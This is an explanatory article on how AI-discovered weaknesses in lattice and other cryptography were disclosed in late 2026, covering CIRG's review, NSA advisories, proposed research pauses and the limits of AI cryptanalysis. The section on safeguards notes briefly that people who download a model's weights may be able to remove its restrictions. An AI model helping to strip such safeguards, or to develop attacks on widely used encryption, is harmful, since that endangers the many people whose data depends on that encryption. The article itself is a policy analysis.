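CIRG says Anthropic shared the results with several of the group's members on 16 November. *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) describes the recipients as researchers who later joined the group, so Anthropic seems to have approached individual specialists before it formed.

According to Otto, the US government received its copy on the same day, but Otto's news report is the only source for that date. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* and Chowdhary say only that the government saw a draft before publication, and none of the three names an agency. Someone in government clearly knew about the work in advance, because Constantin reported on 30 November, while the papers were still unpublished, that a US government source had described the result to *New Scientist*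 as theoretical.

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker first, allows time for a fix and then publishes. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, fits lattice cryptography poorly because no single company makes ML-KEM and the new attack was too slow to require a fix. The two weeks were useful mainly because specialists could read the proofs and estimate how much computation the attack needed before the public began asking what the attack meant.

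### A weekend of rumors

On Saturday 28 November, the *Guardian* reported rumors that leading AI companies had made major discoveries in cryptography. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the newspaper had found no company announcement confirming them.

People online went much further. One rumor was that researchers had found a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers, which could expose RSA private keys. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) later recounted another rumor, that AI models were close to settling whether P equals NP. A proof that they are equal could threaten nearly all public-key cryptography if it came with a fast enough algorithm.

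Recent events had made such rumors easier to believe. OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis only a month earlier. In September, the security researcher Steve Weis had used Claude to help factor RSA-896, a challenge number with 270 digits. In *The New Crypto Wars*, Hinchcliffe (2026) attributes that result to better engineering, and Weis said it did not endanger the RSA keys people use, which typically have 617 digits.

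Weis, who now works at Anthropic, also added to the speculation that weekend by posting about CIRG on X. The group's website listed 21 prominent cryptographers who would help organizations respond to breaks in encryption. It also listed a statement as "Forthcoming", which made it look as if a serious break had already happened. On Sunday, Weis wrote that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that the earlier post was not an announcement or a deliberate hint. Free Press Journal later traced the fears to "a single unexplained link", probably the one to CIRG.

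Anthropic did not respond when the news site CyberScoop asked about the group and the rumors. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase tried to reassure its customers on Saturday. It said that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat, and that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical break of a major blockchain's signatures.

### Publication on 30 November

By Monday, much of the story had leaked. Three people told Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, wrote on X that he had obtained a copy of the result. Constantin quotes him as calling it "very significant" but unrelated to RSA. Kobeissi added that it seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude, but withheld further details out of courtesy to the authors.

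Anthropic released the four papers and the Lean proofs late that day, and CIRG published its assessment at about the same time. Few people could have judged a 283-page paper that evening, so it helped that a group of specialists had already worked out what the attack meant for systems in use.

Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing. It said in its announcement on X that the papers were part of its ongoing work on evaluating its models. It also wanted outside researchers to check and test the results. It described the attack as a limited signal that someone might later find weaknesses in structured lattices, which makes publication a kind of early warning. The company stressed that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems, so the usual reason for withholding an attack did not apply.

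In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI defended this kind of research more generally. They argued that it gives defenders time to act and that it builds trust, because cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The argument about trust supports publishing these attempts as well as making them, because they can't affect public trust if nobody hears about them.

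Outsiders also needed the full attack, not just a summary. CIRG could estimate the computing resources the attack would need at real key sizes only because it had the algorithm. Nobody can test the attack by running it, because no suitable quantum computer exists. Ryan told the *Wall Street Journal* that this makes such results difficult to confirm. The written argument and its formal version are therefore almost the only evidence that the attack works.

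Attackers can read the papers too, and CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. But attackers would still need a large quantum computer to use it. In the meantime, defenders can study the same ideas and replace the standards if the danger grows, as long as their systems are built to allow it.

### The government's warning of 2 December

On Wednesday 2 December, soon after the rumors had died down, the US National Security Agency (NSA) revived them by calling on operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that leading AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency did not name the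 companies or the algorithms. The agency also did not say whether the discoveries went beyond those already public.

The NSA told operators to take ordinary practical steps: list where they use public-key algorithms, modernize the systems that issue certificates, find equipment they cannot update, and move to the latest version of TLS. A deadline was also close, as new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January.

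On the same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies said the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, but they too asked industry to upgrade quickly. That evening, eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's guidance in a two-sentence statement that gave no further information about the discoveries.

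Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organizations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex dependencies to speed up their plans, but recommended a measured approach for most others. The US warning did not make this distinction.

These messages were hard to reconcile. On Monday, Anthropic had said that it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On Wednesday, the government told people to move as fast as possible to NIST's post-quantum standards, which include both. The government was not reacting to the lattice papers, although that was the obvious explanation. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the advisory as a response to them, and Chowdhary wrote that they had contributed to it. But the lattice results slightly weaken the case for the standards that the NSA wanted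 people to adopt, so they would have been a strange reason to hurry.

Other reports overstated the danger. Tangermann (2026) acknowledged that no company had publicly announced a break of RSA or similar methods, but the article's headline was *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. The NSA had said only that the discoveries affect the security of some systems, which could mean a complete break or a modest reduction in an attacker's work.

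The uncertainty also affected financial markets. Caputo and colleagues reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, while shares of cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

### The joint statement of 5 December

On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. This made clear that the government's warning had referred to these discoveries, not to the lattice papers.

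OpenAI and Anthropic described the weaknesses only in general terms. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) noted that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said whether the discoveries break them or merely weaken some assumptions behind them. It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses.

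Anthropic said it had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around its most capable models, and that it would not publish its methods or exact discovery timelines. It was also adding safeguards to stop its models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Without such safeguards, keeping the methods secret might achieve little, because someone else could use a similar model to rediscover them.

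The companies also said that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government "promptly" and had since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Outsiders can't check whether the reporting was prompt without knowing when the discoveries were made. In *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Faisal (2026) relays a Reuters report that offers a partial clue. Reuters's sources said that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October at the NSA's request, and Google's since November. OpenAI had paused too, though it is unclear when.

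If that is right, Anthropic was discussing its cryptographic work with the NSA weeks before it sent out the lattice drafts. It may have found the lattice results before the pause, or the pause may not have covered them. Either way, the request did not stop Anthropic from publishing.

The government coordinated its message with the companies this time. The White House shared the companies' statement on social media, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton called on AI companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in a September accord with the White House. An unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that nobody needed to hoard food.

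Both companies said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and their critical systems sooner. A faster migration takes money and staff, so this commitment is better evidence of how seriously they take the weaknesses than the wording of the statement. The schedule also suggests they do not expect to need the protection within weeks.

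### Google's zero-knowledge proof

Withholding the details of an attack was already becoming more common. In a 7 April post, Cloudflare (2026) reported that Google had greatly improved the quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. Google withheld the algorithm and released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the details behind it.

In a simple example, Alice has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince Bob, who is color-blind, that their colors differ. Bob puts the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess and would be right half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Bob can be nearly certain that the colors differ, though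 he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Google's proof used far more elaborate mathematics for a similar purpose, so that other researchers could become confident that Google had a better algorithm without learning how to build one. Oratomic published its 10,000-qubit estimate on the same day, explaining its basic approach but deliberately leaving out crucial details.

At the end of 2025, Aaronson warned that the people who estimate how large a quantum computer must be to break real systems would at some point stop publishing, to avoid helping adversaries. Cloudflare concluded in April that this point had passed. The limited information was still enough for Cloudflare to set the 2029 deadline, which it later moved to 2027.

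### Why Anthropic published one set of findings and withheld the other

The lattice papers and the undisclosed weaknesses are near the two extremes of what a company can do with a discovery of this kind:

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | Structured lattices, at sizes nobody uses | Some cryptography now in use |
| What is public | The papers, the algorithm and the Lean proofs | That the weaknesses exist, and that they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards |
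| What is not public | Most of the project's history | The affected systems, the severity, the methods and the exact discovery dates |
| Who knew before the public | Selected cryptographers and the US government, from 16 November | The US government, from an unknown date |
| Outside assessment | CIRG's, on the day of release | None published |

The most important difference is that publishing the lattice attack puts nobody at risk in the near future. In July, Anthropic likewise published its attack on HAWK, which was still only a candidate scheme. Publishing a weakness in something that millions of people rely on could help attackers long before everyone had replaced it. A fix for ordinary software may take days or weeks to reach most users, but replacing a widely used form of cryptography takes years.

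Secrecy also does less harm here than it usually would. Organizations already needed to replace RSA and elliptic curves because of quantum computers, and the companies say that the new standards do not share the undisclosed weaknesses, so the remedy is the same whichever current system is affected. But naming the system would help people decide what to replace first. Neither the NSA nor the companies have given enough information for an organization that can afford to upgrade only a third of its equipment next year to choose that third well.

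The companies' argument that early discovery gives defenders time also works better for the lattice results than for the other weaknesses. Any cryptographer can now study the lattice attack and design around it. For the other weaknesses, the extra time helps only people who know what to defend or are willing to replace everything vulnerable as fast as they can.

Google's approach falls between the two, but Anthropic and OpenAI might not have been able to copy it. A zero-knowledge proof has to prove a specific claim, and Google's was fairly safe to state. Cryptographers had known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, so they learned only that it would be easier than they had thought. To prove something similar, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to name an affected system and say how weak it is, which is the information they are withholding.

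They could instead show the evidence to independent cryptographers in confidence, as Anthropic did with the lattice drafts. They haven't said whether they have done so. For now, the public has to rely on the word of two companies and a government that consulted them on the message. The three have at least made their claims openly and staked their reputations on them.

### Objections to the process

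Johnson called the disclosure of the two findings "messy and confusing" and blamed the lack of detail for increasingly dire speculation. The confusion about the lattice papers lasted only a weekend, but Anthropic could have shortened it by saying on Saturday that it was about to publish a theoretical result that did not concern RSA. Instead, the public learned this on Monday from Kobeissi and an anonymous official. Anthropic could have issued a two-sentence statement even if it wanted to avoid encouraging more rumors or to wait until CIRG's assessment was ready.

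The confusion after 2 December is harder to excuse. A statement that day that the government's warning was unrelated to the lattice papers would have revealed no more about the secret weaknesses than the statement on 5 December did. The delay was probably because two companies and several agencies had to agree on the wording, but they had presumably known for some time that the NSA would issue its advisory.

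Anthropic accurately stated on 30 November that the lattice results had no practical consequences for current systems, but many people took the papers to be the whole explanation for the rumors. Tangermann wrote that the release had seemed to end days of speculation. Anthropic almost certainly knew by then that it had found something else, and it let that impression stand. Its best defense is that it was still consulting the government about the other findings and could not correct the impression without revealing that those findings existed.

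Anthropic chose who got private access to the lattice drafts, and some of those people then helped write the main independent assessment of them. CIRG's website did not explain how it chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority, and the person who drew attention to the group works for Anthropic. All this could make outsiders doubt the group's independence.

There are good replies to doubts about the panel's independence. Relatively few people can evaluate a quantum attack on module lattices, so any serious reviewer was likely to come from the same small community. Many of CIRG's members care more about their reputations than about one company's approval. The group also asked AI companies for information that Anthropic had not published, including failed attempts and the effort behind them. Anyone who distrusts the panel can study the papers directly. The undisclosed weaknesses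 can't be checked this way, so the independence of whoever has reviewed them matters much more.

Anthropic also controlled the timing. No rule required it to tell anyone about the lattice attack, wait two weeks or publish at all. Academic cryptographers have the same freedom, and Chen and Simon both released their claims without a public expert assessment alongside them. But an academic usually has one result at a time. A company whose models produce many results can choose which to release and in what order, and the public can't tell what it is holding back. The fuller reporting CIRG requested would help, but it is voluntary.

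Some critics question whether the companies should be doing this research at all. The commentator Graham Lovelace argued that they never asked this, and that governments, businesses and individuals now have to deal with the consequences. The companies reply that the weaknesses already existed and that others besides American laboratories are looking for them. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

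That reply is persuasive about finding weaknesses, since an adversary who found one first would use it secretly. It is less persuasive about who pays, because two of the richest technology companies made the discoveries, but hospitals, small businesses and local governments will have to do much of the work of replacing old cryptography. The eight companies that backed the government's guidance said they were working to help organizations make the change, but did not say how.

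### The role of the NSA

The government may soon have more influence over such research. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, and Faisal both relay the Reuters report that the NSA is considering new restrictions. These would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, reduce commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses with AI, and give the agency a first look at any significant findings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

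The government runs many of the most sensitive systems, and a first look at the findings meant it could begin protecting them before a weakness became public. It could also warn everyone else, as it did on 2 December. An agency that only wanted to exploit the new weaknesses would have had little reason to tell the public to abandon the affected systems.

The NSA's job includes breaking other countries' codes as well as protecting its own, and it has a poor record on public standards. Hinchcliffe cites Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained how someone who knew a secret relationship between its parameters could predict its output. Leaked documents later described NSA efforts to influence commercial cryptography so that the agency could exploit it, and NIST dropped the method from its draft guidance in 2014. Hinchcliffe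 objects to letting a single institution decide who may know about the newly found weaknesses, but says the evidence so far does not establish that they are deliberate.

The restrictions also probably would not work, because they would bind American companies and their customers but not researchers elsewhere. The joint statement of 5 December makes much the same point. That argument is in some tension with the companies' reported decision to pause their own research at the NSA's request. The companies may see a short pause as a reasonable precaution while they migrate their systems, and a permanent restriction as a mistake.

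As of 7 December, these were reported proposals, and Hinchcliffe notes that their authority, scope and enforcement remain unclear. If the NSA had to tell affected users within a fixed time after its first look, the arrangement would resemble the coordinated disclosure that software companies already practice. Without a deadline, the agency could keep a weakness secret for as long as it found it useful.

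## What the episode shows about AI as a tool for cryptanalysis

People on both sides of the dispute over the NSA's proposals assume AI models can find serious new attacks, but they disagree about whether this helps defenders more than attackers. Cryptographers also have to decide what it means when a model finds no attack, and how much they can still trust a system because people have studied it for years.

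### New attacks at research level

There is good evidence that AI can find new attacks. Three independent researchers confirmed the lattice attack for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), and one researcher called it a surprise "as a theoretical matter." The July attack on HAWK is less ambitious but easier to verify, because Anthropic released code that runs it. That attack also led NIST to drop HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026).

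In July, Anthropic said Claude was doing cryptographic research "at the level of top experts." That description fits the attacks better than the rest of the research. In the AES project, Claude was poor at judging which problems were worth attempting, and people needed weeks to check its result. The Lean proofs reduced the checking needed for the lattice papers, but people still had to work out what the attack meant for real systems.

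It is also unclear how often these searches succeed, because the public has mostly seen the successes. A fixed set of test problems would help, since a model's score would reflect its failures too. Anthropic has worked with researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on such a test, CryptanalysisBench, which packages many ciphers so that anyone can try different models on them.

Ben-Sasson (2026) suggests in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that AI succeeded with lattices because structured lattices contain patterns, which AI is very good at spotting. Ben-Sasson wants wider use of hash-based cryptography, which has fewer patterns to find, but does not propose abandoning lattices overnight. Ben-Sasson has a commercial interest in hash functions as the head of StarkWare, whose proof system relies on them.

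The public results fit this explanation only loosely. Claude exploited symmetries in both HAWK and module lattices, but specialists had known for years that module lattices were symmetrical. The hard part was finding a way to use that symmetry. Claude also broke reduced versions of LEA and Serpent, two ciphers whose designers tried to leave no pattern an attacker could use.

Claude improved attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, by less than a factor of ten. This is mildly encouraging for hash-based schemes, although people had already broken SHA-1 and Anthropic has not reported how hard Claude tried. Hash functions can provide signatures, but nobody knows a practical way to build public-key encryption from them alone.

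### What a failed search is worth

Claude did not find a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, or any better attack that runs on ordinary computers. That is reassuring only if the search would probably have found a weakness if there were one.

Suppose a cryptographer thinks a scheme has a 10% chance of containing a serious weakness, and then learns that an AI search found nothing. How much the estimate should fall depends on how good the search was:

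| Chance that the search would find an existing weakness | Chance of a weakness after the search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

For the middle row, imagine 1,000 such schemes, of which 100 are weak. The search finds 50 of the weak ones. Of the 950 schemes with no reported weakness, 50, or 5.3%, are weak. If a poor search finds no weakness in a scheme, the cryptographer has learned almost nothing about whether the scheme is weak.

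The AES project shows that an early failure can be misleading. Anthropic could have stopped after Claude's first runs and truthfully reported that a leading model had tried to improve the attacks on AES and failed. The same model later did improve them, mainly because a researcher had pushed it to keep looking for new ideas.

A few hours into the work on seven rounds, Claude was still trying simple attacks, and it could have spent millions more tokens on them. The amount of computing alone would not have revealed this problem. To judge a failed search, outsiders need to know how long the model worked, which methods it tried, and why it abandoned them.

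A lab could estimate how well its searches find flaws by running them on schemes with known flaws. One such scheme is SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition that turned out to be breakable on a laptop in an hour. But current models have probably read about that attack, so a fairer test would use new schemes in which a cryptographer has hidden flaws.

CIRG asked AI labs to report what they tried, what resisted attack and how hard they worked, covering both the systems in use today and those people may rely on in future. These reports would supply much of the missing information. CIRG also called for broader investment in cryptanalysis and in the design of stronger systems.

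Anthropic published prompts for the AES attack and a record of Claude's reasoning when it found the main idea, which shows that a lab can release this kind of detail. Similar records would be even more useful for a failed search, which produces no attack that others can run and check.

But complete reporting could expose weaknesses that a lab is trying to keep secret. Suppose a lab announces that it will test ten widely used systems, and later reports that it failed to break nine of them. Readers can guess that it broke the tenth. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold undisclosed findings, so they may have to delay reporting their failures or leave some out. They have less reason to withhold their work on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, since they have already said the secret weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

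The new theorems about unstructured lattices are a different kind of evidence, because a correct proof is equally convincing whether it took an hour or a year. CIRG could give weight to these results without knowing how much effort Claude had put in, though they don't prove that any lattice problem is hard.

Goldwasser (2026) hopes that AI will help establish fundamental limits on what it takes to break a system (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). A proven limit would be far better than any failed search for an attack, because it would cover methods that nobody has thought of. But it would be extremely hard to obtain, because a proof that no fast algorithm can solve LWE would also settle whether P equals NP.

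Failed searches also go out of date as models improve. If the labs have paused their cryptographic research, as Reuters reported, a few months without new attacks would not count as a failed search.

### Defenders and attackers

Defenders benefit most when AI finds a flaw in something that is not yet in use. Claude's attack on HAWK came before anyone depended on the scheme, so NIST could drop it. Flaws in cryptographic libraries, the code that programs use for encryption, are harder to deal with, but maintainers can usually issue a fix quickly. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found errors in several major libraries. A weakness in the mathematics of a widely used system is much worse, because an attacker who knows it can exploit it until the system is replaced, which takes a long time.

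Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, still thinks the research should continue, because AI helps test cryptography more thoroughly. Nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, so adversaries could make the same discoveries. But Goldwasser accepts that researchers may need to delay publishing an attack on a system in use, and welcomes closer cooperation with security agencies.

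Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Most homomorphic encryption relies on structured lattices, so Goldwasser has a commercial interest in public confidence in them. But the argument for more testing doesn't depend on that interest, since more testing could also damage the company's products.

Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that restrictions would leave the public and the US government more exposed. One of Castro's examples is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993. Government agencies would have held keys to the messages it protected. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in the design, and the government eventually abandoned the chip. The case shows the value of outside testing,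 but because Blaze was examining a proposed system, it is a closer precedent for HAWK than for a secret weakness in cryptography that billions of people use.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues more directly for a pause in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). US intelligence officials reportedly fear that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, and Mowshowitz points out that nobody can steal an attack that a lab hasn't developed. He also thinks governments can largely stop this kind of research in practice, and rejects the idea that they can't restrict mathematics.

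Mowshowitz estimates that a pause by the three leading labs would gain a few months to a year or two, because general progress in AI would keep making attacks easier to find. He acknowledges that defenders would not know in the meantime which systems were about to fail, and that many weaknesses might appear at once if the labs resumed the work. He would accept these drawbacks if the consequences of breaking encryption were bad enough, and wants the government to make that decision.

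How long a pause is worthwhile depends partly on how far behind other countries are. A source in Geo News' reprint of a Reuters report, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The investor Nic Carter, who opposes the pause, puts the gap at six to nine months, and Mowshowitz puts it closer to 12. Anthropic's pause had lasted nearly two months by early December, about two-thirds of the shortest estimate and a sixth of the longest.

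Pausing work on attacks against the older systems does limited harm, because defenders already know to replace those systems. But a broad pause also stops the labs from testing replacements such as ML-KEM. If ML-KEM has a practical weakness, it would be much better to find it before everyone has finished adopting the system.

It would be difficult for the government to pause only the work on older systems, because that work is hard to separate from designing new ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that designing a resistant algorithm requires looking for attacks, many of which can probably be applied to older algorithms. He concluded that the government should decide how the work is done and who sees the results.

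AI seems clearly useful to defenders for testing new designs and finding mistakes in software. For systems already in wide use, whether it helps defenders more than attackers depends on whether defenders can replace those systems before an attacker finds or steals the same weakness. Goldwasser is probably right that others will eventually make the same discoveries. But a full replacement takes years, so even a 12-month lead helps mainly if people start replacing the systems at once.

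### Safeguards and honest researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI say their stronger safeguards against code-breaking will apply to the models they use internally as well as the ones they sell. They have not explained how the safeguards will work. AI companies commonly train a model to refuse certain requests or use a second program to screen them.

Both methods will make it hard to distinguish an attacker from an honest researcher, because the two may make the same request. A designer who wants to know whether a new scheme is safe has to try to break it. CIRG used AI models to optimize the lattice attack before estimating the computing resources it would need against ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A strict safeguard might have blocked that request, leaving the public with a less reliable estimate.

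Other recent work could run into the same problem. Olejnik and Naskrecki used AI agents to find failures in published constructions, and Smart used ChatGPT to develop an attack on some versions of Ring-LWE. The companies' wording might allow some of this work, since it covers only "widely used cryptography." However, researchers often study a widely used system by attacking a weakened version. Claude's attack on seven rounds of AES threatened nobody, but a safeguard meant to protect AES could easily have stopped it.

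Safeguards will also do little to stop someone who has another capable model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own computers and may be able to remove its restrictions. A well-funded attacker could do this with the best model available, while a student or a small company might give up after a refusal from a commercial service.

Companies could ease this problem by giving approved researchers access to less restricted models, but deciding whom to approve would be hard. If the companies or the NSA required US security clearances, they would exclude many leading cryptographers. At least five of CIRG's 21 members, for example, work outside the United States. A source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could even lose access to their own work if it were classified. According to Geo News, the AI companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign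 experts or limit key research to American staff.

Restricting access would make failed searches harder to interpret too. If only a few labs can use the strongest models for cryptanalysis, nobody else can repeat a search that found nothing. That would make the details CIRG requested even more important to outside researchers.

### How much long experience is worth

Cryptographers trust most of their hard problems because capable people have failed to solve them, sometimes for decades. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that all public-key encryption depends on the unproven assumption that some mathematical operations are easier to do than to undo. Shor's algorithm showed that this assumption can fail for quantum computers, and AI could find further exceptions.

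The lattice attack weakened one such assumption. Aaronson wrote on 30 November that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. After seeing the paper, he added a qualification, quoted by Tsai, that the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can make the running time grow more slowly with the rank. The attack contradicts earlier beliefs about how the difficulty grows with the degree, but it has not yet shown that the standards are insecure.

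Years of study never guaranteed that a scheme was secure, and SIKE was broken without any help from a language model. But with AI, a new attempt can more quickly exceed the effort that went into earlier ones. Suppose 50 specialists have each spent a quarter of their working time on a problem for ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to 250,000 hours. A thousand copies of a model, running day and night for 30 days, would run for a total of 720,000 hours.

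An hour of a model's work may accomplish much more or much less than an hour of a specialist's. The copies also reason similarly, so they may all make the same mistake and are less likely than 50 people with different training to try different approaches. Still, the comparison shows why ten years without an attack is weaker evidence of security once strong models can work on the problem.

The July results suggest that heavily studied ciphers are still harder for AI to weaken. AES has had more study than almost any other cipher, and Claude made the best attack on its seven-round version only 200 to 800 times faster. Claude also cut the number of message pairs needed to attack 13 rounds of LEA, a much less studied cipher, by a factor of about 2^68. These figures measure different things, and Anthropic may have worked harder on one cipher than the other. But they are consistent with Anthropic's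 warning that many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny and may contain weaknesses that models will soon find.

The undisclosed weaknesses could be much stronger evidence against relying on long experience, because they are in cryptography that already protects the internet. Outsiders can't compare them with the years of study that missed them until the companies name the systems and say how serious the weaknesses are.

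Cryptographers have some practice coping with this uncertainty. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) observes that they design their field around the possibility that its methods will become obsolete. Like CIRG, Knodel recommends using a variety of algorithms and building systems that can switch algorithms when necessary.

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG, thinks cryptographers will need to do more than this. Knodel reports that he warned against depending solely on "the hope that our existing assumptions survive AI" and called for considerable resources both to attack those assumptions and to find stronger ones. Goldwasser recommends choosing keys large enough to withstand improvements that AI may bring. Larger keys can absorb a moderate improvement in known attacks but may be little help against a fundamentally better method,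 so Goldwasser's advice works best alongside Vaikuntanathan's.
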